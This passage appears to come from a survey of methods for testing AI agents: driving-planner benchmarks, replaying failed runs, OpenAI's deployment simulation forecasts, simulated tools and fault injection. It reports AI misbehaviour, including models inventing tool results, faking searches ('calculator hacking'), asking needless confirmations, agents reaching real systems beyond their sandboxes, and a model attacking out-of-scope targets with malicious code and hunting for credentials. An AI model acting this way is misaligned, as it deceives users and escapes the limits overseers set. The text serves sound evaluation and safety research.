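PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner tested, although it receives only the centre line of its route and its own recent movements, and no information about other vehicles. Once it has to steer, its small errors accumulate until it is in positions that no human driver was in, and in one example it leaves the road. In the same example, IDM picks a different lane from the human and drives safely, but the open-loop test penalises it for the difference.

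PDM-Hybrid shows even more clearly that a planner's open-loop score can rise without any improvement in its driving. It changes PDM-Closed's planned path only beyond the first two seconds, and the simulator steers by those first two seconds. PDM-Hybrid therefore drives the same as PDM-Closed, although its open-loop score is twice as high.

Putting the planner in control doesn't fully solve the problem if the other traffic is still a recording. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind it won't slow down in response. Reactive traffic fixes this but replaces real drivers with a model of them. The human driver's recorded path scored 94 among the recorded vehicles and 80 among the reactive ones, presumably because the human had been responding to cars that now moved differently.

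nuPlan's reactive vehicles also follow IDM. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that this may favour a planner using the same rule. PDM-Closed could have benefited too, but since it does just as well in recorded traffic, the advantage is probably small.

Later benchmarks are a compromise, because full closed-loop simulation requires a lot of computation. *NAVSIM* (2024) takes a single plan from the planner, simulates the car following it for a few seconds among recorded traffic, and scores consequences such as collisions instead of resemblance to a human driver. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the original version of NAVSIM as open-loop, since the planner never sees the results of its actions. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a second stage, in which the planner has to respond to synthetic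 views of the road chosen according to what it did in the first. The resulting scores correlated strongly with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, while older measures of distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with them.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) tested this on a different simulator, Bench2Drive, in which the traffic reacts. NAVSIM's score correlated strongly with closed-loop driving across eight planners, though it misranked some of them. Distance from the human's path showed no correlation across seven planners. With only seven, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically clear, so this result is weak by itself, but it agrees with what researchers found in nuPlan.

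A shop could use NAVSIM's approach to test its refund agent. It would show the new agent each recorded timeout, ask for one next action, and mark the agent down only if that action is another payment, whether or not it matches the old agent's action. This needs no sandbox and would catch the fault as described. But an agent that checked the first payment, misread the answer and then paid again would pass. *NAVSIM* reports a related limit. Its score agreed better with 4-second closed-loop driving tests than with 15-second ones.

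### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers also branch from failed runs to find out what went wrong. Reading the transcript often isn't enough to tell. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, rechecked 29 failures in which human annotators had marked the decisive mistake, and considered the annotation uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, and in others two agents had misunderstood each other. Edited replay tests a diagnosis by changing one thing in the recorded run, continuing live from there and checking whether the failure goes away.

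The simplest edit is to let the agent make the same decision again. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, keeps the actions before a chosen step, draws a new action at that step and runs the agent forward from there, repeating this many times. For the recorded double payment, in a sandbox where the first payment always times out, redrawing the decision to pay again (model[3]) would prevent the failure 96% of the time. Redrawing the first decision, to look up the order, would appear to work equally well, because the agent then makes all the later decisions afresh. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference. This rule correctly picks model[3], because redrawing the final message to the customer does not prevent the failure when the money has already gone.

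This rule can't handle a failure that needs two separate mistakes, so Shah's tool can also divide the blame using Shapley values. These average a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. In a synthetic example where two steps were equally responsible, the tool gave them values of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested both methods only on synthetic examples with known answers, so their accuracy on real agents is unknown.

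DoVer makes larger edits. It uses a language model to guess where the run went wrong and rewrite the plan or an instruction at that point, then resumes the run from a saved checkpoint. On tasks that mostly involved searching the web, 18–28% of the edited attempts succeeded. But between 29% and 67% of the diagnoses remained inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, DoVer instructed a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing that.

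An agent that succeeds after an edit may have succeeded by luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan and colleagues simply reran 536 failed tasks from the start, up to three times each, and 6.9% of them succeeded. They also reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. One supposedly repaired run, which had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, never found the weather data and guessed 30%, which was the accepted answer. Restoring the record up to the faulty step and continuing from there gives a steadier but still imperfect comparison. The original failure recurred in 81% of these continuations, compared with 68% of complete reruns.

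In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a placebo to account for luck. They collected 62 failures by agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunds and product recalls. A second model reads the failed run and chooses one action to replace. The harness restores the state before that action, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, it does the same but keeps the original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The placebo is needed because restarting from a random step without any edit succeeded 28% of the time.

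Grok 4.7 raised the success rate by 51 points (95% interval 40 to 63), the most of the 13 models. This is good evidence that models can often find a useful correction in this environment, but much weaker evidence about which model is best, since none of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. When they asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all 62 failures again, its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but it chose the same step just 74% of the time. Its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average, so a developer investigating one incident should request more than one diagnosis.

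A successful correction also doesn't have to be made at the original mistake. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and sends the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount can repair the run. Canale and Soulis count both as right, which is reasonable for someone who wants a fix, but it doesn't show why the agent failed.

All of these methods assume that the harness has restored the original situation, including hidden state such as the position of a random number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that neither DoVer nor Causal Agent Replay reports a measurement of how often restored runs match the originals. Canale and Soulis check that every recorded observation recurs exactly before they make an edit, and their simulated shop has no randomness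 of its own. Gonuguntla compared only the codes that show whether each command succeeded. These matched 99.99% of the time, but a command can succeed in both runs and still print different output.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how restoring a saved state can go wrong unnoticed. They saved snapshots of 24 situations in an environment whose tools fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, so all five copies drew the same random numbers as one another but not the ones drawn in the original run. Saving that position removed every difference. The final task result was the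 same throughout, so a tester who compared only results would have missed the problem.

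## Replaying real traffic to forecast failures

The branching experiments in the previous section start from hand-picked runs, usually ones that had failed. They can show how a new agent handles a lost confirmation, but not how often it will fail in a normal month. To estimate that, a developer has to start from a random sample of all the old agent's runs, so that each situation appears about as often as it does in real use.

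OpenAI replays real traffic to forecast a model's failures before releasing it, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the method's forecasts with what the models did after release. Most of the evidence comes from ChatGPT conversations, which are easier to replay than an agent's work because many replies need no tools. The paper also applies the method to coding agents.

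### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from those that users recently sent to the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
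4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

This is a branching rollout that stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but it didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. But the old model wrote its side of every prefix, so a prefix can't contain trouble that the new model would have caused earlier in the conversation. If the new refund agent tends to misread orders and confuse customers, few old conversations will include a customer confused in that way.

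The fifth step makes the forecast checkable, which is unusual for a safety test. But the check uses the same graders as the forecast. For example, a grader that reads only the refund agent's last message would miss every double payment, both before and after release. The forecast and the measured outcome would then match at zero even though double payments were happening.

### How good the forecasts were

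Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, developers' own applications and any conversation with an attached file. A GPT-5 grader checked replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest covered dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool call.

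OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, the most common category was over a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, so even a rough idea of which categories were common would be enough to get a high correlation.

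Predicting what will change is harder. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, for nine of the disallowed-content categories. Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across these nine categories and the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

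Three of the baseline's six errors concerned extremism. None of the models gave unsafe answers to the extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change, which counted as wrong. For the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the baseline seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the baseline 9. The simulation seems better at detecting large changes, which matter most for a release decision, but the evidence comes from only a handful of cases.

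### Assuming that nothing changes

A much simpler forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall.

Rates per 100,000 replies for some of the categories, including the best and worst forecasts, were:

| Behaviour | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
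|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast level.

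Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count. If the forecast rate is p and the graders flag K of N replies, the score is

**−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N**

and lower is better. The same proportional error costs more when the behaviour is common. The simulation's largest gain over the old rates, on tool results, therefore almost cancels its largest loss, on invented facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

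The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is expected because a forecast of no change can't be far off when the rate barely changes, while the simulation adds its own errors. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change, so they can't pick the better method for each one.

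When the forecasts were made also matters. Williams and colleagues publicly registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the simulation, registered revised forecasts on 20 April and looked at the outcomes from the next day. They then found errors in both baselines, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. The table shows how many categories each version won. The p-value is the chance of a result at least that favourable if neither method were really better:

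| Version | Against old rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they had no statistically clear advantage over either baseline. The team still hadn't seen the outcomes when it made the April forecasts, so those are a fair test of the improved method. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

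Even less evidence supports the audit for new misbehaviour. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They simulated GPT-5.1's release in hindsight and found that the audit would have caught it. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release found nothing new. They calculate that this rules out any new type occurring in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 examples, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a type with at least 10 examples, and one success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that.

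### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. This gives three rates for each behaviour:

- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's prefixes
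- S, from GPT-5.4 answering its own prefixes in the simulation
- R, the real rate after release

The overall error is then a product:

**R/F = (S/F) × (R/S)**

F and S differ only in the prefixes, so S/F is the error from shifted conversations. S and R involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so R/S is the error from the environment.

Most of the error in the worst forecasts came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Shifted prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator hacking error, leaving a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, and say they have since fixed this.

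The two errors can also cancel. If F is 20, S is 10 and R is 20, the forecast is perfect even though each part is off by a factor of two. So a good forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is faithful, and fixing only one of the errors can make the next forecast worse.

The conversations also change over time. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI changing the models' instructions after release. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better. OpenAI likewise warns in its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, that such estimates reflect one point in time.

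By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, improvements to the simulation had changed the method so much that it could no longer fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. It could still measure the environment error using GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. To predict changes, OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models, so that shared errors would partly cancel.

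### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public dataset of about a million chats. Its creators collected the chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these chats.

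Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for categories involving dishonesty from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically clear.

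In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, so old conversations can reveal a fault that only the new model has. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting.

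Public data do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained any misbehaviour. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations meant to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the eleven models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured models from its own company, but that wouldn't explain the agreement between the rankings.

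The researchers offer two explanations but don't know which is right. A model's everyday faults may help predict its serious ones, or Petri's overall score may also mostly reflect everyday faults. If the second is right, neither ranking is much use to someone worried about rare failures.

### Why the agent doesn't get live tools

An agent's next step may be to delete a file or pay a refund, and the result depends on things outside the conversation. Connecting the unreleased agent to the real tools would give realistic results, but the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. For instance, replaying old refund tasks with live tools could pay customers a second time even if the agent made no mistakes.

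Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that agents had reached real systems outside their tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the containment that the company has since adopted for training. Its frontier models train in low-privilege sandboxes on virtual machines, inside a cluster cut off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The company says it learned from the incident that sandboxing alone isn't enough, so it also monitors the models' behaviour.

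Rebuilding the outside world exactly is usually impractical. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and company systems, most of which have changed since. Williams and colleagues therefore use a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the reply whenever the agent calls a tool. They give it four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded reply. For a similar call, it can adapt the recorded reply.
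- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy of the project in a container, an isolated environment where it can run commands and return the real output. This works only for commands that need no network or other outside system.
- **A database of past tool calls and replies.** These come from other conversations and show what a given tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

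The fourth aid could be misleading for the refund agent. Suppose the new agent takes over after a recorded timeout and checks whether the first payment went through. At the time, the payment service would have listed one refund. If the simulator queries the service today, it will find two, because the old agent paid again. The simulator might use the dates to work out the right answer, but if it ignores them, it would report a second refund that hasn't happened yet in the new agent's run.

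Even with read-only access, an agent can leak private information in a search query to whoever runs the search engine, so the simulator has to check requests before passing them on.

### Fooling a judge

To test the simulator, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each task, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools' responses. The researchers then showed a judge, again GPT-5.4, the earlier conversation followed by the real and simulated continuations in random order, and asked it to pick the real one.

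Without the four aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the team tested helped by itself, and the benefits added up. The real and simulated continuations came from different models, so the judge could have used differences in style as a clue. But the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn, so the result applies to a simulator tuned against this kind of judge.

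Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks with simulated tools, and it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in the real runs. The same comparison had exposed the large environment errors in ChatGPT, so this result in a harder setting is encouraging.

Neither result is much evidence that the simulator handles rare tool replies correctly. Suppose a simulator imitates every ordinary reply perfectly but never produces a lost confirmation, which occurs in 1 of 20,000 real runs. A perfect judge could recognise the real run only in those cases and would have to guess in the rest, so it would be wrong 49.9975% of the time instead of 50%. Even with 120,000 comparisons, chance can move the result by about 0.3 percentage points either way, more than a hundred times the 0.0025-point difference. Yet tests in this simulator could not reveal that the refund agent pays twice after a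 timeout, because no timeouts would occur.

Giving the simulator the original run helps most here. If the payment service timed out in the recording and the new agent makes the same call, the simulator can return the same timeout, so rare events keep roughly their natural frequency. Williams and colleagues note that this may be important because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The recording is less useful when the new agent takes a different path, which happened at the first action in most of Gonuguntla's early swaps.

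Even after copying a timeout faithfully, the simulator has to decide whether the payment went through. The database of past replies shows what payment services usually answer, but that answer may be wrong for this payment. If the simulator invents a plausible "payment not found", the new agent will reasonably pay again. The grader will then blame the agent for a double payment or miss one, depending on whether it assumes the first payment went through. A judge comparing the two continuations would see nothing odd, since "payment not found" is a normal reply.

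An average near 50% can also hide failures in both directions. The judge would average 50% if it always spotted the fake in half the tasks and always preferred the fake in the other half. The test covers only tasks for which OpenAI still had the complete code, so it leaves out those that depended on something OpenAI couldn't recover, which may well include some of the strangest situations.

### Forecasts for coding agents

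OpenAI has since used simulated tools to compare new coding models before release. Its monitor, a model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions, rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

The simulation predicted more level-3 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the new model. This may be the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, but OpenAI doesn't publish the two figures side by side. Some of the prefixes also came from real use of a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's traffic.

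OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redid the last turn of the same 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at level 3 or above and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. Because there were so few flags, the plausible range for the fall is wide, from about 30% to 70% if the flags are treated as independent. Astra did get more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials.

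Neither model received a level-4 flag, which marks misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 tasks rules out only rates above about 1 in 18,000, and only if the monitor would have detected such misbehaviour.

In both studies, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one about 42% of the time, less than the 49.5% in the original test. These studies used a different judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agents and tasks, so it's unclear whether the simulations were worse or the judge was better. Astra's reasoning also more often showed awareness of being tested than the reasoning in the original traffic did, a problem covered in a later section.

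Simulated tools can also let testers observe actions that would be unacceptable on a live system. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated cybersecurity challenges in which other models generated the response to every tool call and no real network was reachable. The setup made it look as if Astra had been given internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. On the live internet, that code could have ended up in a real project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 2 of 500 runs.

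### What past traffic can't contain

A behaviour at OpenAI's stated limit occurs in about 1 in 200,000 messages, so a sample of 200,000 replies has only a 63% chance of containing at least one example. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require 96 examples, or about 19 million replies. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for it, which a later section explains.

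A random sample of 10,000 of the refund agent's old tasks would probably contain no timeouts, so the shop would do better to pick out its 100 or so recorded timeouts first. The random sample is still useful because it may reveal common faults the shop never thought to look for.

Picking out recorded cases doesn't help if a situation has never occurred. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the shop lets its agent issue store credit for the first time, no old conversation will contain a customer asking to turn that credit back into cash. If the payment service introduces a new kind of error next month, none of the two million records will include it, so someone will have to add it to the test.

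## Injecting faults into tools, messages and services

If the refund shop expects a new kind of error from its payment service, it doesn't have to wait for one to appear in its records. It can return the error to the agent itself during a test. Engineers call this fault injection. The tester chooses:

- a boundary, such as the call to the payment service
- a fault, such as a confirmation that never arrives
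- a time, such as the first payment of the run
- a frequency, such as once per run or on every call

The tester then runs the same task with and without the fault and compares the results.

Fault injection comes from dependability testing, where engineers imitated hardware faults in processors and memory instead of waiting for real ones, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Messages Go Wrong*. Netflix later helped establish chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause failures in a live service to check that it can handle them.

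The clean run is necessary because an agent can fail or slow down without an injected fault. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by one second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. Over 30 tasks with five runs each, the faulted runs took 59 seconds longer on average, with a median increase of about 7 seconds. They attribute this to the delay cascading through later steps. But a delay doesn't change a message's content, and ChatDev's runs may vary in length anyway. Comparing clean runs with one another, as Gonuguntla's controls did for swapped models, would show how much of the slowdown the delay caused.

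The tester also has to confirm that the fault happened. Of the 16,200 faults that Zhou and colleagues scheduled in their main experiment, 318 never occurred because the run ended before reaching the chosen message.

### Which faults the agent can see

The same broken server can produce very different replies, so it helps to sort faults by what reaches the agent:

| Fault | Example for the refund agent | What the agent can notice |
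|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | "Payment service unavailable" | The error |
| Delay | The order lookup takes 30 seconds | The wait, if anything measures it |
| Silence | The order lookup never answers | Nothing, until a time limit ends the wait |
| Plausible but wrong reply | The lookup gives a price of $600 instead of $60 | Nothing |
| Duplicated or reordered message | The customer's request arrives twice | Perhaps the repetition |
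| Action succeeds but appears to fail | The payment goes out but the confirmation gets lost | An error, but not the payment |

A fault is silent if nothing the agent receives marks it as a fault. Wrong replies and many duplicated or reordered messages are silent. The lost confirmation is partly silent, because the agent can see that something went wrong but not that the money has been sent.

Silent faults matter because most protective software responds only to reported errors. If the lookup returns the wrong price, no code retries the call and no alarm goes off. The agent refunds $600, and the log looks like that of any other refund.

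*AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that alters replies before they reach the agent. Five agents were each tested ten times per fault. They passed 184 of 200 tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 in which the tool returned bad data. Ten tests are too few to compare individual agents on one fault, but the overall gap is large.

### Two broad tests

Gupta (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in *ReliabilityBench*, on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling returns. Each model powered both a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures. In the runs with injected faults, the test harness was set to disrupt about 17.5% of tool calls with timeouts, rate limits (refusals because the agent has sent too many requests), incomplete or outdated replies, and changed data formats.

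The benchmark took 1,280 runs. Its headline result, a fall in the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the tasks, not from the faults. Faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gupta also tested some of the faults separately, with 80 runs each. There were 79 successful runs with timeouts alone, 78 with incomplete replies, 77 with a mixture of faults, and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but only four runs separate the best result from the worst. The refund agent's double payments would cause about three failures in 80 runs, even if every run contained a lost confirmation, so they could easily go unnoticed in a test of this size.

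AgentChaos injects faults into the language model's replies instead of the tools'. Its developers tested five agent systems with four models on seven benchmarks, using 65 fault settings. Most of the settings combine three choices:

- one of six faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30% of its length, garbled text or the wrong format
- a target: the model's text or its tool calls
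- a frequency: once, on the first three calls, on 30% of calls at random or on every call

The developers' project page gives no total number of runs. The table shows how far the success rate fell on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in percentage points averaged over the fault settings:

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
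| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder, which passes its work through a fixed sequence of steps, lost by far the most with every model. In the developers' own figures, EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other three models, which contradicts their claim that the systems rank identically with all four. An agent's design clearly can matter more than its model, but only MapCoder's losses differ markedly from the rest.

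Cut-off replies were the most harmful of the six faults. Agents usually noticed server errors and timeouts and tried again, but a cut-off reply looked complete, and the agents kept working from it. Attempts to diagnose this fault from the agent's output were right only 4.3% of the time.

### Taking the faults from bug reports

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) studies the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The injected faults come from public bug reports, whereas Gupta and the AgentChaos developers chose their own mixtures.

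They collected discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through MCP and kept 57,240 threads after filtering. GPT-4o labelled each thread with the kind of failure it described, if any, and how the failure behaved over time. A permanent failure recurs on every call until someone fixes it, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a transient one clears up by itself. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand as a check.

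The injector chooses each fault in proportion to how often its label appeared. Of 13,824 threads with a usable label, 9,075 described a permanent explicit error, so the injector picks that fault 65.6% of the time. Explicit errors of all kinds make up 71% of injected faults, wrong or malformed replies 19%, and delays and missing replies 10%.

Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that bug reports over-represent persistent, reproducible failures. Few people will report a timeout that disappears on the second attempt. Permanent failures make up 91.3% of the mixture and transient ones 0.75%. Iannillo and colleagues call the mixture a stress profile because it reflects how often people report each failure, not how often it happens in use.

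The experiment had an even higher share of permanent faults. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, partly because the injector triggers intermittent faults less often than the reports imply. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about temporary faults like the refund agent's timeout.

Iannillo and colleagues ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. Each combination of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times without the injector, three times with the injector switched on but injecting nothing, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. The second condition checks whether the injector itself disturbs the agent, and the injector had no noticeable effect.

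Faults cut the average task-completion score, as judged by another model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. About 93% of the faulted runs still finished, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than crashes. Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because if the only suitable tool has stopped working, even an ideal agent can only report the failure, not complete the task.

The average also includes 55 of the 450 fault-injection runs even though no fault occurred in them. In some of these runs, the agent never called a tool. One such agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Without the 55 runs, the score fell by 67% instead of 60%. The 67% figure is closer to a conditional failure rate because it covers only runs in which a fault occurred.

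The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the results are too uncertain to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Agents in the LangChain framework seemed to handle faults best, but they met an average of 2.3 faults per run, compared with 8.6 for agents in the MCPBench framework. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of better error handling from that of fewer faults.

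### When the action succeeded

A timeout in Gupta's harness returns an error message without running the tool. The tool also doesn't run when the MCP study injects an explicit error or a missing reply. Retrying after these faults is therefore always safe, and an agent that paid again after every timeout would do well. Neither test includes the fault that makes the refund agent pay twice.

Xu (2026) injects that fault in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. For example, a payment service may ignore a second request with the same reference number.

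In 100 trials, Xu let an action take effect and then dropped or delayed the reply. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing the status of a case. Three simpler versions of the software around the agent sent the request again, and each repeated the action in 66 of the 100 trials. The other 34 trials were all status changes, which the receiving system allowed only from a particular earlier status, so it rejected the second request.

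Xu's full version recorded each action before sending it. It also gave each action a fixed identifier so that the receiving system could ignore repeats. After a failure, it checked with the receiving system whether the action had taken effect, a step called reconciliation. This version repeated no actions and resolved all 100 cases. When Xu switched off only reconciliation, the software still repeated no actions, but in all 100 Linux cases it could not determine whether the action had taken effect.

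For a $60 refund after a timeout, the possible responses compare as follows:

| Response to the timeout | Customer receives, if the first payment went through | Customer receives, if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Send a new payment | $120 | $60 |
| Assume that the payment went through | $60 | Nothing |
| Stop without checking | $60, but the shop doesn't know | Nothing, and the shop doesn't know |
| Repeat the request with the same reference number | $60 | $60 |
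| Ask the payment service, then pay only if necessary | $60 | $60 |

The table shows why a tester should inject both versions of the timeout. If the tester injected only the version in which the refund went through, an agent that never retries would pass every test but leave some customers without a refund.

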